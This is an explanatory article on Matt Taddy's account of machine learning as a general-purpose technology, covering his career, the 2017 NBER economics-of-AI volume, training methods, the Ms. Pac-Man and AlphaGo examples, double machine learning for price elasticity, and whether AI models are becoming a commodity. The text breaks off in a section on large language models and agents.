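# Matt Taddy on machine learning as a general-purpose technology and what it means for the economy

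## Who Matt Taddy is and where his account of AI comes from

Matt Taddy is a statistician and Amazon vice president who has written about machine learning, the family of methods behind current artificial intelligence (AI), and its place in business and the economy. In his fullest statement on the subject, the book chapter *The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence*, Taddy (2019) argued that machine learning had become a general-purpose technology, like the electric motor. He also argued that engineers build an AI system by breaking a hard problem into many simple prediction tasks and giving each one to a machine-learning component. He wrote for people building businesses around the technology and for economists studying it, and he hoped that clear definitions would reduce the ambiguity in debates about AI's effect on productivity and its need for data.

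### Career

Taddy came to economics from statistics. He studied philosophy and mathematics, then mathematical statistics, at McGill University in Montreal, and earned a doctorate in applied mathematics and statistics from the University of California, Santa Cruz in June 2008, according to his curriculum vitae (Taddy 2018). That year he joined the University of Chicago Booth School of Business as an assistant professor, and by 2016 he was a full professor of econometrics (the statistical measurement of economic relationships) and statistics. He developed the school's data science curriculum, according to the bookseller Porchlight Books' profile, *About Matt Taddy*.

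From 2014 he combined the professorship with work in industry, first as a research fellow at eBay and from 2016 as a principal researcher at Microsoft, where he founded and led a project called ALICE (Automated Learning and Intelligence for Causation and Economics). The team wanted to automate economic decisions by combining machine learning with econometrics. It worked on setting prices, measuring whether advertising and sales strategies pay off, and designing incentives in health care and education. The team focused on causation because it believed that making good policy in a complex economy requires knowing why the economy moves as it does. In 2017 Taddy became Microsoft's head of economics and data science for business AI.

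He left Chicago for Amazon in 2018, as a vice president. By late 2019 he was chief economist for the company's North America Consumer organization and ran a team of engineers, scientists, economists and product managers called "economic technology". In an interview from that time, Amazon Science's *Business data science is a lot more than just making predictions*, he said that he has no doctorate in economics and described his work as applying mathematical and statistical tools to economic problems and, more recently, to business ones. By about 2022, when Amazon Science interviewed him for *New data-science textbook explains the ‘why’, rather than the ‘what’ of decision-making*, he had moved further from research to run Private Brands, the business that develops Amazon's own-label shampoo, batteries, T-shirts and other goods.

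Taddy has been vice president of Supply Chain Optimization Technology at Amazon since 2023, according to the February 2026 version of *Matt Taddy*, his entry in the business directory The Org. The entry is a weak source because it also lists him as still studying for the doctorate he finished in 2008.

### The Toronto conference and its volume

The chapter came out of an effort to get economists to take AI seriously as a subject. In September 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held its first conference on the economics of AI, in Toronto. Three University of Toronto economists, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, organised it and edited the volume that followed in 2019. The little economic research on AI at the time drew on older technologies such as factory robots, which the organisers thought captured only part of AI's economic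 reach.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reprint part of the invitation in their *Introduction* to the volume. They asked recipients to imagine that leading economists had met in 1995, just before the internet began to transform industries, to plan research on it. The 2017 meeting was to do the same for AI, with some 30 economists setting an agenda for the next 20 years. Each was to write up and present ideas on a topic within their expertise, and a discussant would respond. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Russ Salakhutdinov, all pioneering AI researchers, came to explain what the technology could do and what it might soon do. The organisers wanted informed speculation more than finished research and put few constraints on the authors.

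That licence affects how much weight readers can give Taddy's chapter. In it he defines terms, explains algorithms and argues from examples, mostly from games and the technology companies he knew. He reports no new data and tests no hypothesis.

In their introduction, Agrawal and his co-editors give Taddy the job of explaining the technology to economists. He wrote the second chapter. It follows a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, and precedes the editors' own paper, which treats AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. Taddy supplies what the editors call "micro-level detail on the nature of AI as a technology", with particular attention to deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and to reinforcement learning, in which a system gathers its own training data by experiment.

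The editors also note a difference in vocabulary. They find three meanings of "artificial intelligence" in the volume: machine learning, a hypothetical machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, and automation in general. Most of the contributors mean machine learning, but Taddy treats machine learning as one component of an AI system, which as a whole takes over complex tasks once reserved for people. The editors and Taddy therefore often mean different things by "AI". But when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call AI a general-purpose technology, they are largely making the same claim that Taddy makes about machine learning.

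It is unclear whether Taddy presented the paper in Toronto. The editors added a few papers that nobody had presented there, because the ideas had come up in discussion. Their introduction describes discussants' comments on the chapters immediately before and after his but mentions none on his own, which would fit a late addition but doesn't prove that his chapter was one.

### General-purpose technologies

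The idea of a general-purpose technology was well established by then. Agrawal and colleagues take their definition from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in which a general-purpose technology is one that a wide range of sectors use and that keeps improving. They add that such technologies are enabling, meaning that they create opportunities for others to make their own inventions around them. Steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet are all examples. A new drug would not qualify, however many lives it saved, because few industries outside medicine would have a use for it.

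Economists often return to the electric motor because its gains came from an unexpected source. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines, so each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts saved some energy and gained little else. The larger change came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the floor in the order of the work, put up different kinds of building and choose different sites. Agrawal and colleagues, citing a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, attribute most of the motor's effect on productivity to this flexibility in factory design and location, and less to cheaper energy.

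The benefits of any later general-purpose technology should therefore arrive late, because firms must first redesign their operations around it, and most of the spending should go on things other than the technology itself. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson apply both expectations to AI. They consider four explanations for why measured productivity grew slowly while AI advanced quickly: false hopes, faulty measurement, gains that merely move income from one firm to another, and delays in implementation. They judge delay the most likely, because firms still lacked the skills, processes and business models to go with the technology. They note that in the previous wave of computerisation, investment in such intangible assets was about ten times the direct investment in hardware.

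Taddy, who cites a later survey by Bresnahan for the concept, uses the same comparison, writing that general-purpose machine learning, and deep learning in particular, "is the electric motor of AI". If the analogy holds, machine learning is important, but a firm that adopts it without changing how it operates should gain very little.

### Machine learning and prediction

Taddy defines machine learning as the field concerned with building reliable predictions automatically from complex data. Suppose a shop wants to predict which orders customers will return. It has records of past orders, including the product, price, size, customer's history and whether the order was returned. A machine-learning algorithm searches those records for combinations of features associated with returns. It then produces a model, a formula that no programmer writes by hand, which uses the details of a new order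 to calculate the probability that the customer will return it.

Agrawal and colleagues use "prediction" in a broader sense than usual, to mean using available information to fill in missing information. The missing information may be about the future, as with the returned order, but it does not have to be. A program that recognises the object in a photograph is predicting the label a person would give it, and a translation program is predicting the sentence a translator would write. This is how a statistical technique can be used in search engines, image recognition and translation, the examples the three editors give.

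Practitioners judge a model by its errors on data that was not used to fit it, usually through cross-validation. With 10,000 past orders, for example, they might divide the orders into five groups of 2,000, fit the model on four groups and measure its errors on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been left out once, then average the errors. They use the version of the model with the lowest average error. Without such a test, an algorithm could score perfectly by memorising the quirks of its training records and then fail on new orders.

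Taddy trained in statistics and credits statisticians with many of machine learning's best ideas, but the two fields usually have different goals. A statistician often wants to understand a model's parameters, for instance whether price affects returns and by how much. Machine-learning researchers have mostly cared whether the forecast is right, and Taddy warns them against reading any structural meaning into the numbers inside a fitted model. In his view prediction is the easier problem, and machine learning moved quickly because it concentrated on prediction.

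Taddy has also said throughout his career in industry that machine learning is limited to predicting a future that looks mostly like the past. He illustrated this with prices at an Amazon Business conference in Arizona, as reported in FreightWaves' *Amazon VP explains how to move past limits of machine learning* (2022). An algorithm analyzing past sales may find that revenue goes up when prices go up. One common reason is that shops charge more when demand is already strong, so a manager who raised every price because of this pattern would be doing something the old data do not describe. Taddy told the audience that Amazon randomly changes the prices of many items each week to see how customers respond. The ALICE team had set out to answer what happens when a company does something new, which is a different question from the one that predictions from old records answer.

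### Sources for his views

Taddy has explained his account of AI in a handful of sources that overlap heavily. *The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence* (Taddy 2018) is an NBER working paper with nearly the same text as the book chapter published a year later. He adapted the material from his textbook *Business Data Science* (2019), so the textbook and the chapter are closer to one source than two. In a 2019 interview with Amazon Science, he repeats the distinction between machine learning and AI almost word for word, including the "dumb" algorithms that handle the separate tasks. Another source is a masterclass he gave in Singapore in 2017.

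Around 2022 Taddy published a second textbook, *Modern Business Analytics*, with Leslie Hendrix of the University of South Carolina and Matthew Harding of the University of California, Irvine. They wrote it for students with less background in mathematics and programming. Taddy told Amazon Science that he had "doubled down" in it on the question of why things happen, with one chapter on experiments and another on finding causes in data that didn't come from experiments. He made all of these statements in 2022 or earlier, before businesses took up large language models, the systems trained on huge quantities of text that now dominate discussion of AI. His claims about how AI systems work therefore describe an earlier generation of them.

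Taddy also had a commercial interest in the subject. He wrote the chapter while working at Microsoft, and by the time it appeared in the book he was at Amazon. Both companies sell machine learning through their cloud-computing services, as he mentions in a footnote. He draws on both in the chapter, borrowing Microsoft's in-house phrase "System of Intelligence" for a complete business solution, taking his main worked example from Maluuba, a company that Microsoft owned, and using Amazon's checkout-free shops to show AI moving into physical spaces. Amazon published both interviews, and the first was partly a recruitment piece. It ran ahead of the American Economic Association's annual conference, and the interviewer asked for his pitch to economists thinking of joining the company. That is a reason to treat his remarks on whom firms should hire with some caution. The chapter is less promotional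 than these ties might suggest, since he concedes that businesses were still waiting for AI systems that would bring a real increase in productivity.

In the chapter, Taddy did not forecast economic growth, estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate or take a position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Other contributors to the volume wrote about growth and jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo examined how automation displaces workers from some tasks while new tasks create demand for them elsewhere. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled growth, including the extreme case of an AI that improves itself, and found that even then the parts of the economy that are essential and hard to improve could hold growth back.

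## Why Taddy calls machine learning a general-purpose technology

Taddy applies the label to machine learning, not to AI as a whole. He describes the AI of the 2010s as "a new class of products growing up around a new general purpose technology", which is machine learning. An AI system relies on deep learning much as a washing machine relies on an electric motor, and it likewise does only one job. A warehouse and a hospital could start from the same image-recognition network, but a system that handles one retailer's refunds is of little use to anyone else.

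Taddy is referring to the machine learning of the 2010s. The field was decades old by then, and he sees deep neural networks as a rapid evolution of it, not a new invention. But the tools had become easier to use. People who knew a business and had some quantitative training could now use them without being experts in computer science or statistics. Taddy calls these tools, above all deep neural networks, general purpose machine learning because they work on many kinds of data with little hand-tuning.

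### What made the tools general

Taddy calls machine learning a general-purpose technology partly because engineers can test models on data held back from training. They keep the version that makes the fewest errors on that data, so they don't need a theory of why it works. Taddy admits that this trial and error can be slow and frustrating. But because the test gives a single score to improve, a computer can run the search, and software increasingly does. The same procedure then works for product returns, X-rays or loan defaults, without a specialist adapting the model to each.

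Another reason is that engineers can reuse parts of a neural network. A network consists of simple units, or nodes, arranged in layers. Each node multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights and adds up the results. In the most common type, it passes the total on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and 1, the node's output is 4. If the second weight is −1, the total is −2 and the output is zero. Training a network means finding good weights.

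In the 1990s researchers usually built neural networks with one or two very wide layers. In theory these could approximate any function, but they needed enormous amounts of data, and by the end of the decade neural networks were just one method among many. Taddy credits a 2006 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues with drawing attention to networks with many layers. In 2012 Hinton and two co-authors used one to beat the existing results in ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition contest, and deep learning entered the mainstream.

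The early layers of a deep network can be specialised for one kind of data. For photographs they combine neighbouring pixels, and for text they turn words into lists of numbers. The later layers are generic and combine the outputs of the earlier ones. Engineers can therefore swap layers between projects, "like Lego blocks" in Taddy's phrase. A shop that wants to predict returns from product photographs could take its early layers from a network that another team trained on general images, then train the rest on its own orders.

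Taddy shows the practical difference with a program that answers customers' questions, such as why a computer won't start. In older AI, engineers wrote a dialogue tree by hand, with a reply for each thing a customer might say, and had to foresee all the main problems. A program that uses machine learning learns from the company's old support conversations to reply as its human agents did. According to Taddy, the engineer who installs it only has to start the training. That is too optimistic, because earlier in the chapter he suggests that builders of such systems first map out what customers want and then use different routines for different needs. Old conversations also include the agents' mistakes and lack information about newer products.

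### Many cheap steps instead of a few exact ones

To train a network, a computer adjusts the weights to reduce the "loss", a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The standard method was gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

Ω(new) = Ω(old) − C × ∇L

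Ω is the set of all the weights, ∇L is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), and C sets the step size. If a weight is 2.0, its slope is 0.5 and C is 0.1, the new weight is 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95.

The exact gradient is a sum over every record in the dataset, so if there are a hundred million records, the computer has to go through them all before it can change a single weight. Stochastic gradient descent follows the same rule but estimates the gradient from a small random sample, perhaps 100 records. The estimate is noisy but right on average. If the step sizes meet some basic requirements, the weights still settle at a point that no small change can improve. The statisticians Robbins and Monro published the idea in 1951.

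Taddy attributes the preference for noisy steps to a shortage of computation. Statisticians and economists usually worry about having too little data, but companies that train neural networks often have more than they can process. Suppose a company can run 100 million calculations, each of which finds the gradient for one record. It could take 100 steps, computing the exact gradient over the same one million records each time. Or it could take a million steps, using 100 new records each time, and the model would learn from 100 million records. The random error in each step would be about 100 times larger than if the company averaged over a million records. But the aim is to predict new cases, and learning from 100 times as much data usually helps with that more than making each step precise.

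Speed and accuracy also tend to go together under this method. If new records have stopped changing the weights, the model must already be predicting unfamiliar cases about as well as it can. Taddy thinks this helped to turn deep learning from a science into an engineering discipline, because engineers could concentrate on making training faster. The argument is strongest when every batch is new, because a computer that goes through the same records many times can still fit their quirks. Taddy also describes a common safeguard called dropout, in which the computer ignores a random selection of weights at each step.

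The video-game industry had already developed hardware suited to all this arithmetic. A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws an image by calculating many pixels at once, and training a network also requires huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Training began as a side use for GPUs and became one of their makers' most important markets.

### Cheaper tools and the industries around them

Taddy expected machine-learning tools to keep getting cheaper and faster through better algorithms, chips and software for connecting the tools to business systems. He also regards change in neighbouring industries as a defining feature of a general-purpose technology. He pointed to suppliers such as chip makers, which were redesigning their products for neural networks, and Google, which had designed its own processors for them. He also cited new products on the customer side, such as self-driving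 cars and conversational agents.

Taddy thought trained neural networks "might become a commodity in the near-term future", something buyers can get from any seller at much the same price. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sold basic transcription and image classification through their cloud services, at low prices that mostly matched. He thought the market for trained networks might become part of the competition for cloud customers. He did not expect the same of domain structure, the knowledge of a particular business that people use to split its problems into prediction tasks.

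Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb take a related approach, treating AI as "a drop in the cost of prediction." They study what happens in an organisation when that cost falls, whereas Taddy explains the technical reasons it falls. They also disagree with Taddy about the main complement to prediction, meaning what gains value as prediction gets cheaper. The three economists think it is human judgment, which they define as knowing how much each possible outcome is worth, and Taddy thinks it is domain structure.

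The cost-of-prediction argument is that when prediction gets cheaper, people use it in places where it didn't pay before. Suppose an online shop can check each order for fraud. One order in 1,000 is fraudulent and would cost the shop $40, so catching every fraud saves 4 cents per order. The check also blocks one honest customer per 1,000 orders, which the manager estimates costs $10, or 1 cent per order. Each check is therefore worth 3 cents to the shop, which won't use it at a price of 5 cents. If the price falls to 1 cent, the shop checks every order and gains 2 cents each time.

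The manager's $10 figure is a judgment. If she decides that insulting an honest customer costs $40, the check is worth nothing and the shop shouldn't run it even at 1 cent. Taddy would focus on an earlier stage, when someone has to know that thieves use stolen cards, take over customers' accounts and falsely report missing parcels, and that each kind of fraud may need its own prediction. The shop needs both this knowledge and the manager's judgment. Judgment is less prominent in Taddy's account but still part of it, because his systems learn by maximizing a reward and somebody has to decide what counts as one.

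The economist Andrea Prat, commenting on the three economists' paper, gave the harder example of university admissions. A university can train an algorithm to predict which applicants will get high grades, but it can't learn from those predictions or from past admissions data how much admitting such students contributes to its long-term goals. Better prediction therefore makes it more urgent for university leaders to think about what they want.

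### Evidence from research and business

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) ran an early test of the claim on scientific research. In *Deep learning, deep change?*, they started from Taddy's definitions of AI and machine learning and examined about 134,000 computer-science papers posted online. They identified the deep-learning papers with an algorithm that groups related words, then looked for three signs of a general-purpose technology: growth, spread and influence. Deep learning's share of papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, and it rose in virtually every branch of computer science they covered. They measured influence by citations, and in most branches deep-learning papers were over-represented among the most-cited quarter.

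This is decent evidence that deep learning was a general tool for computer scientists, but weaker evidence about the economy, because papers are not products and, as Klinger and colleagues acknowledge, citations may only measure attention. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern provide some of the missing evidence in another chapter of the volume that includes Taddy's. They found that research on learning algorithms shifted rapidly towards applications after 2009, including in sciences other than computing.

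Businesses began using machine learning later. Timothy Bresnahan, who helped define general-purpose technologies in 1995, saw little use of AI outside the internet giants as late as spring 2018. Taddy's working paper came out that year, so his claim that machine learning was a general-purpose technology was as much a forecast as a description.

The fullest recent test of whether the term fits concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code and runs mostly on deep neural networks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), four economists at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve, ask in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* whether it is widely used, whether it leads to further inventions and whether the core technology keeps improving. They find the case that it is a general-purpose technology "compelling" overall, though the evidence is uneven.

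Wide use was the hardest criterion to meet. The US Census Bureau found about 9% of firms using AI, while the consultancy McKinsey put the figure at 72%. The Census Bureau sampled firms of all sizes and asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, whereas McKinsey heard mainly from large corporations and counted use in any part of the business, such as marketing. Workers seemed to be ahead of their employers, as 40% of working-age American adults in another survey had used generative AI. These figures all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so they probably understate use today.

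The evidence on further inventions was somewhat stronger. Baily and colleagues point to coding assistants, more capable robots and software that takes notes for doctors. They found the clearest evidence in the core technology, where the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months up to 2024. The price of graphics chips per trillion calculations a second also fell by about 24% a year, from $1,163 for a $349 chip from 2007 to $20 for a $299 chip from 2024. Taddy expected such improvements in algorithms and chips to make the tools cheaper.

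AI's effect on suppliers has since spread well beyond the chips that do the calculations. According to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, the market-research firm IDC found that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory-chip capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and smartphone shipments to fall 14%, with a similar fall in personal computer shipments. It doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028.

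The shortage is also changing how memory makers do business. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that the company is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding agreements that last several years. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that AI companies and cloud providers are signing deals of three to five years. This is the kind of supply-chain change Taddy described, on a much larger scale. It can't prove his claim by itself, because a boom in a single product could also use up a supplier's capacity. He also didn't mention that the technology might make other electronics more expensive.

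### Has machine learning become a commodity?

So far the forecast is right about older abilities and wrong about the newest ones. Prices have fallen. According to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, OpenAI charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than for the weaker GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A smaller new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matches GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI is undercutting its own earlier product, which suggests that better technology can lower prices even when no rival sells the same thing.

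Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, threaten the leading companies' prices more directly. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They noted fears that such models would turn the whole business into a commodity.

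Harder tests have since shown a larger gap. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its overall index, on which the best open-weight model scored 46 and the leader 58, a gap of 12 points compared with 3 on the old version. Because the tests changed, this isn't evidence that open models fell back, but it does suggest that the old tests didn't measure a real difference. The developer of the top open-weight model also hadn't released its weights yet, and the best model that anyone could download scored 32.

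Prices at the top don't look like those of a commodity either. Among the ten highest-scoring models in that comparison, the cost per task ranged from $0.96 to $13.04. Customers are still spending heavily on the leading companies' products, and Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion. High revenue alone doesn't rule out a commodity, since oil companies have it too, but together with such a wide range of prices, it suggests that many customers don't regard the cheaper models as good enough substitutes. The speed of progress may also help the leaders, because a rival that matches last year's best model may still be well behind. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did.

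Taddy's guess about the cloud companies was only somewhat more accurate. The companies sell access to AI models, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's through Azure. But in November the two highest-scoring models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which weren't among the three cloud providers he named.

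## How Taddy builds an AI system out of prediction tasks

In Taddy's account, a firm that has bought a good trained network still lacks most of an AI system. His slides *Econ.AI*, from his time at Chicago and Microsoft, describe such a system as a combination of domain structure, data generation and general purpose machine learning. Machine learning makes the predictions, domain structure determines which predictions are needed, and data generation determines where the system gets new data to improve them.

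### The three parts

Domain structure is easiest to find in games because their rules are written down, and Taddy thinks this is why AI companies like to use games to demonstrate their systems. A shop has no such rules, so a system built for one needs a theory of how customers behave. One network might forecast how a price cut will affect sales of one coffee, but some of the extra buyers will have switched from other coffees. The system therefore needs an economic model of demand to connect the forecasts for different products. That model also has to tolerate errors, because every component makes some, and Taddy warns against economic theories that hold only under very narrow conditions.

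Data generation is an active plan for producing new data. A system usually starts from a fixed dataset, such as records of how people have played a game, and then learns from the results of its own actions. Taddy uses the term "reinforcement learning" for all active data collection, though other researchers often reserve it for particular algorithms.

Taddy's example is a website choosing which advertisement to show. If it always shows the one with the best record so far, it may settle on the first that anybody clicks. If it always chooses at random, it never uses the click data. He explains a compromise from 1933 called Thompson sampling, which shows each advertisement with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Suppose visitors have clicked on advertisement A 10 times in 100 showings and never on B in 10 showings. If all click rates were considered equally likely at the start,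 there is about a 30% chance that B is better, so B gets about 30% of the next showings. If B still gets no clicks, its share soon falls towards zero.

Experiments like this lose a few clicks. Experimenting in a video game loses nothing, which is another reason AI advanced faster in games than in business.

The three parts also explain why Taddy distinguishes AI from machine learning, which by itself mostly predicts a future that looks like the past. An AI system can do more because people have arranged its predictions to answer a larger question, and because it keeps trying things that its existing data doesn't cover.

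### Ms. Pac-Man and AlphaGo

Taddy's main worked example is the Maluuba program that plays Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. The engineers broke the game into 163 machine-learning tasks, though Taddy writes that people tend to imagine a single neural network playing it. In his description, each square of the board has its own deep neural network, which recommends a direction. Other networks track the ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man, and the system gives more weight to recommendations from squares close to her.

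The researchers' own paper, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), differs on several of these points. It describes a system with a component for each pellet, fruit and ghost in the game. For these components, the researchers used close to 1,800 small lookup tables instead of deep networks. Each table scores every possible move by how well it leads to one location on one of the game's four maps. The whole game has around 10⁷⁷ possible states, but each table has to cover only about a thousand.

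The number 163 isn't in the paper. It probably comes from the publicity, since MobileSyrup's *Canadian AI research team has set a new Ms. Pac-Man world record* lists 154 components for pellets, four for ghosts, four for edible blue ghosts, and one for fruit.

The program chooses a direction by adding up the components' scores:

score of a move = sum over all objects of (weight of the object × value of the move for reaching it)

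In the basic version, a pellet has a weight of 10 and a dangerous ghost −1,000. Microsoft gives the example of 100 components that favour going right, each for its own pellet, and three that favour going left because of a ghost. If everything is equally near, the pellets add 100 × 10 = 1,000 points to the move right and the three ghost components subtract 3,000, so Ms. Pac-Man goes left. A nearby object counts for more only because the tables discount a reward by 1% for each step it takes to reach. Taddy was right about the effect of nearness but left out the larger influence, which is each object's weight.

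Taddy's account of the score also needs correcting. The system did achieve the highest possible score, 999,990, as he writes, but only in a separate experiment by Van Seijen and colleagues. In that experiment, the program memorised sequences of moves that had cleared a level and replayed them when the same level came up again. This worked because the game always started in the same way, and the researchers say that the memory doesn't generalise. Without it, the program scored 25,304 from the usual start and 23,770 from random starting points. The corresponding human scores were 15,693 and 15,375, and no earlier AI system had scored above 6,673.

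A simpler test in the same paper is better evidence for splitting a problem up. A program had to collect five fruits, placed at random among ten possible locations on a grid. Van Seijen and colleagues trained the same neural network once on the total reward and once on ten separate rewards, one for each location. It learned much better with separate rewards. When they also removed the information irrelevant to each location, the network with separate rewards improved again, but the one trained on the total reward got worse.

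Taddy also uses the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He writes that it split Go into even more machine-learning problems than Maluuba's program used. That seems wrong, because although AlphaGo evaluated a huge number of positions, it did so mainly with two networks, a "policy network" that suggested moves and a "value network" that predicted the winner.

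The next version, AlphaGo Zero, combined the two networks into one and learned entirely by playing against itself, without records of human games (Silver and Hassabis 2017). After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis give most of the credit to the new training algorithm rather than to the combined network. The program still used a separate search procedure to look ahead. Taddy cites it as an example of what engineers can achieve by imposing structure on a problem, although its designers had removed some of the structure in the earlier version.

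### Finding the effect of a price

Taddy uses the same method to estimate the percentage by which sales will rise if a shop cuts a price by 1%. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand. A model that simply predicts sales from prices won't estimate this correctly, because strong demand tends to raise both.

In 2017 he taught a way around this that draws on double machine learning, a method by the econometrician Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues. In Chernozhukov's slides *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Causal and Treatment Effects* (2017), the aim is to estimate one quantity of interest, with a margin of error, while machine learning deals with the many other variables that get in the way. Taddy breaks the pricing version into four steps:

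1. Predict each price from information about demand, such as the season and the type of product.
2. Predict sales from the same information.
3. Subtract each prediction from what actually happened, which leaves a price error and a sales error.
4. Regress the sales errors on the price errors. The slope is the elasticity.

Suppose a shop has records for two holiday weeks and two ordinary weeks. The figures below are in logarithms, so a difference of 0.01 is a change of about 1%.

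| Week | Log price | Log sales | Price error | Sales error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday, first | 0.30 | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| Holiday, second | 0.10 | 1.0 | −0.10 | +0.2 |
| Ordinary, first | 0.05 | −0.1 | +0.05 | −0.1 |
| Ordinary, second | −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.1 |

A plain regression of sales on price gives a slope of about +1.7, as if customers bought more because the price went up. The slope is positive because holidays raise both prices and sales. If the shop knows only the type of week, its best prediction is the average for that type. In holiday weeks, the average price is 0.20 and average sales are 0.8, while in ordinary weeks both averages are zero. Subtracting these averages from the actual values gives the errors in the last two columns. In every row the sales error is −2 times the price error, so the elasticity is −2, meaning that a 1% price rise cuts sales by about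 2%.

A person can do this by hand with four weeks and one fact about each. A real shop may have thousands of facts, so it needs machine learning for the first two steps. It should also predict each week's prices and sales with a model fitted on other weeks. Otherwise a flexible model could memorise them, and the errors would contain almost no information.

Taddy demonstrated the method on beer sales data. He first estimated a single price elasticity for all the beers and got −0.23, which he calls tiny. A shop that believed this figure would keep raising its prices because it would expect to lose very few sales. Separate regressions for each beer were no better because the results were too noisy to distinguish from zero.

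He then used the words in the product descriptions, such as the brand, the pack and whether the drink was an IPA or a cider, to pool information across similar products. When he put everything into one lasso, a regression that drops variables with little predictive value, the elasticities were still implausibly small. He says this happened because a single model mixes up two tasks, choosing which influences to control for and measuring the response to price. When he separated the tasks, the elasticities looked economically realistic, though he concedes that there was no correct answer to check them against.

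The method makes the strong assumption that the data hold all the information about demand that the person setting the price had. Suppose the manager raised the price in one ordinary week because she knew that a festival was coming to town, and the festival isn't in the data. The price error is then high in a week when demand is also high, and the shop will underestimate how much its customers dislike high prices. Semenova, Goldman and colleagues, including Taddy, present a research version of the method in *Orthogonal ML for Demand Estimation* (2017). They think the assumption is reasonable inside a firm that has kept all this information, but accept that it may not be realistic for economists outside the firm.

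Adding every available variable can also distort the estimate. If a discount makes more people search for a product, a model that controls for that week's searches will remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure. Semenova and colleagues therefore exclude anything that the price itself might have changed. They also persuaded a major food distributor to set prices at random in different locations, which gave them an independent check. In Taddy's terms this is data generation. Because the prices are random, they don't depend on the manager's private knowledge.

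The method can give biased estimates even with the right variables. *Orthogonal Machine Learning* (2017) reports that, in a simulated pricing problem where many variables affected the outcome, the standard version had a large bias and a more elaborate one had almost none.

Taddy and three co-authors developed Deep IV for cases where some of the demand information is missing. The method needs something that moves the price without affecting demand, such as a supplier's costs or a randomised test (Taddy, Lewis and colleagues (2016), *Counterfactuals via Deep IV*). One neural network uses this to predict the range of likely prices, and another uses those predictions to learn how sales respond to price.

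In both methods the computer makes the predictions, but an economist has to know that demand drives prices as well as sales. The four weeks of figures don't show this, and a model built only to predict sales would correctly associate high prices with high sales.

### Predictions beyond the past

Taddy describes machine learning as a way to predict more of the same, which is hard to reconcile with recent mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann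 Hypothesis*. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so there was no earlier proof to copy.

Taddy was probably making a narrow claim about machine learning on its own, and he expected systems to go further when they could experiment. AlphaGo Zero had already done so. Silver and Hassabis report that it developed unconventional strategies that it had not learned from human games. If Taddy meant more broadly that machine learning can only produce variations on its training data, the proof shows that he was wrong.

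Mathematics also resembles Go in ways that business doesn't. The rules are explicit, and a program can test any number of attempts without losing money. A shop can't look up how customers would react to a price it has never charged, or derive their reaction from logic. Even with a much better model, it would have to try the price or rely on an assumption about how people behave.

The proof is harder to reconcile with Taddy's idea that the components of an AI system are "dumb" and that people provide the structure. Alpöge guided the approach up to a point, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

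### One large model or many parts

Taddy assumed that people would have to divide a problem into parts before machine learning could help. Large language models now handle many tasks that nobody split up for them. The same model can translate a letter, fix a computer program and answer a customer's question without a separate component for each. Many companies also use models as agents, which take a series of actions with tools such as databases and can plan the steps themselves.

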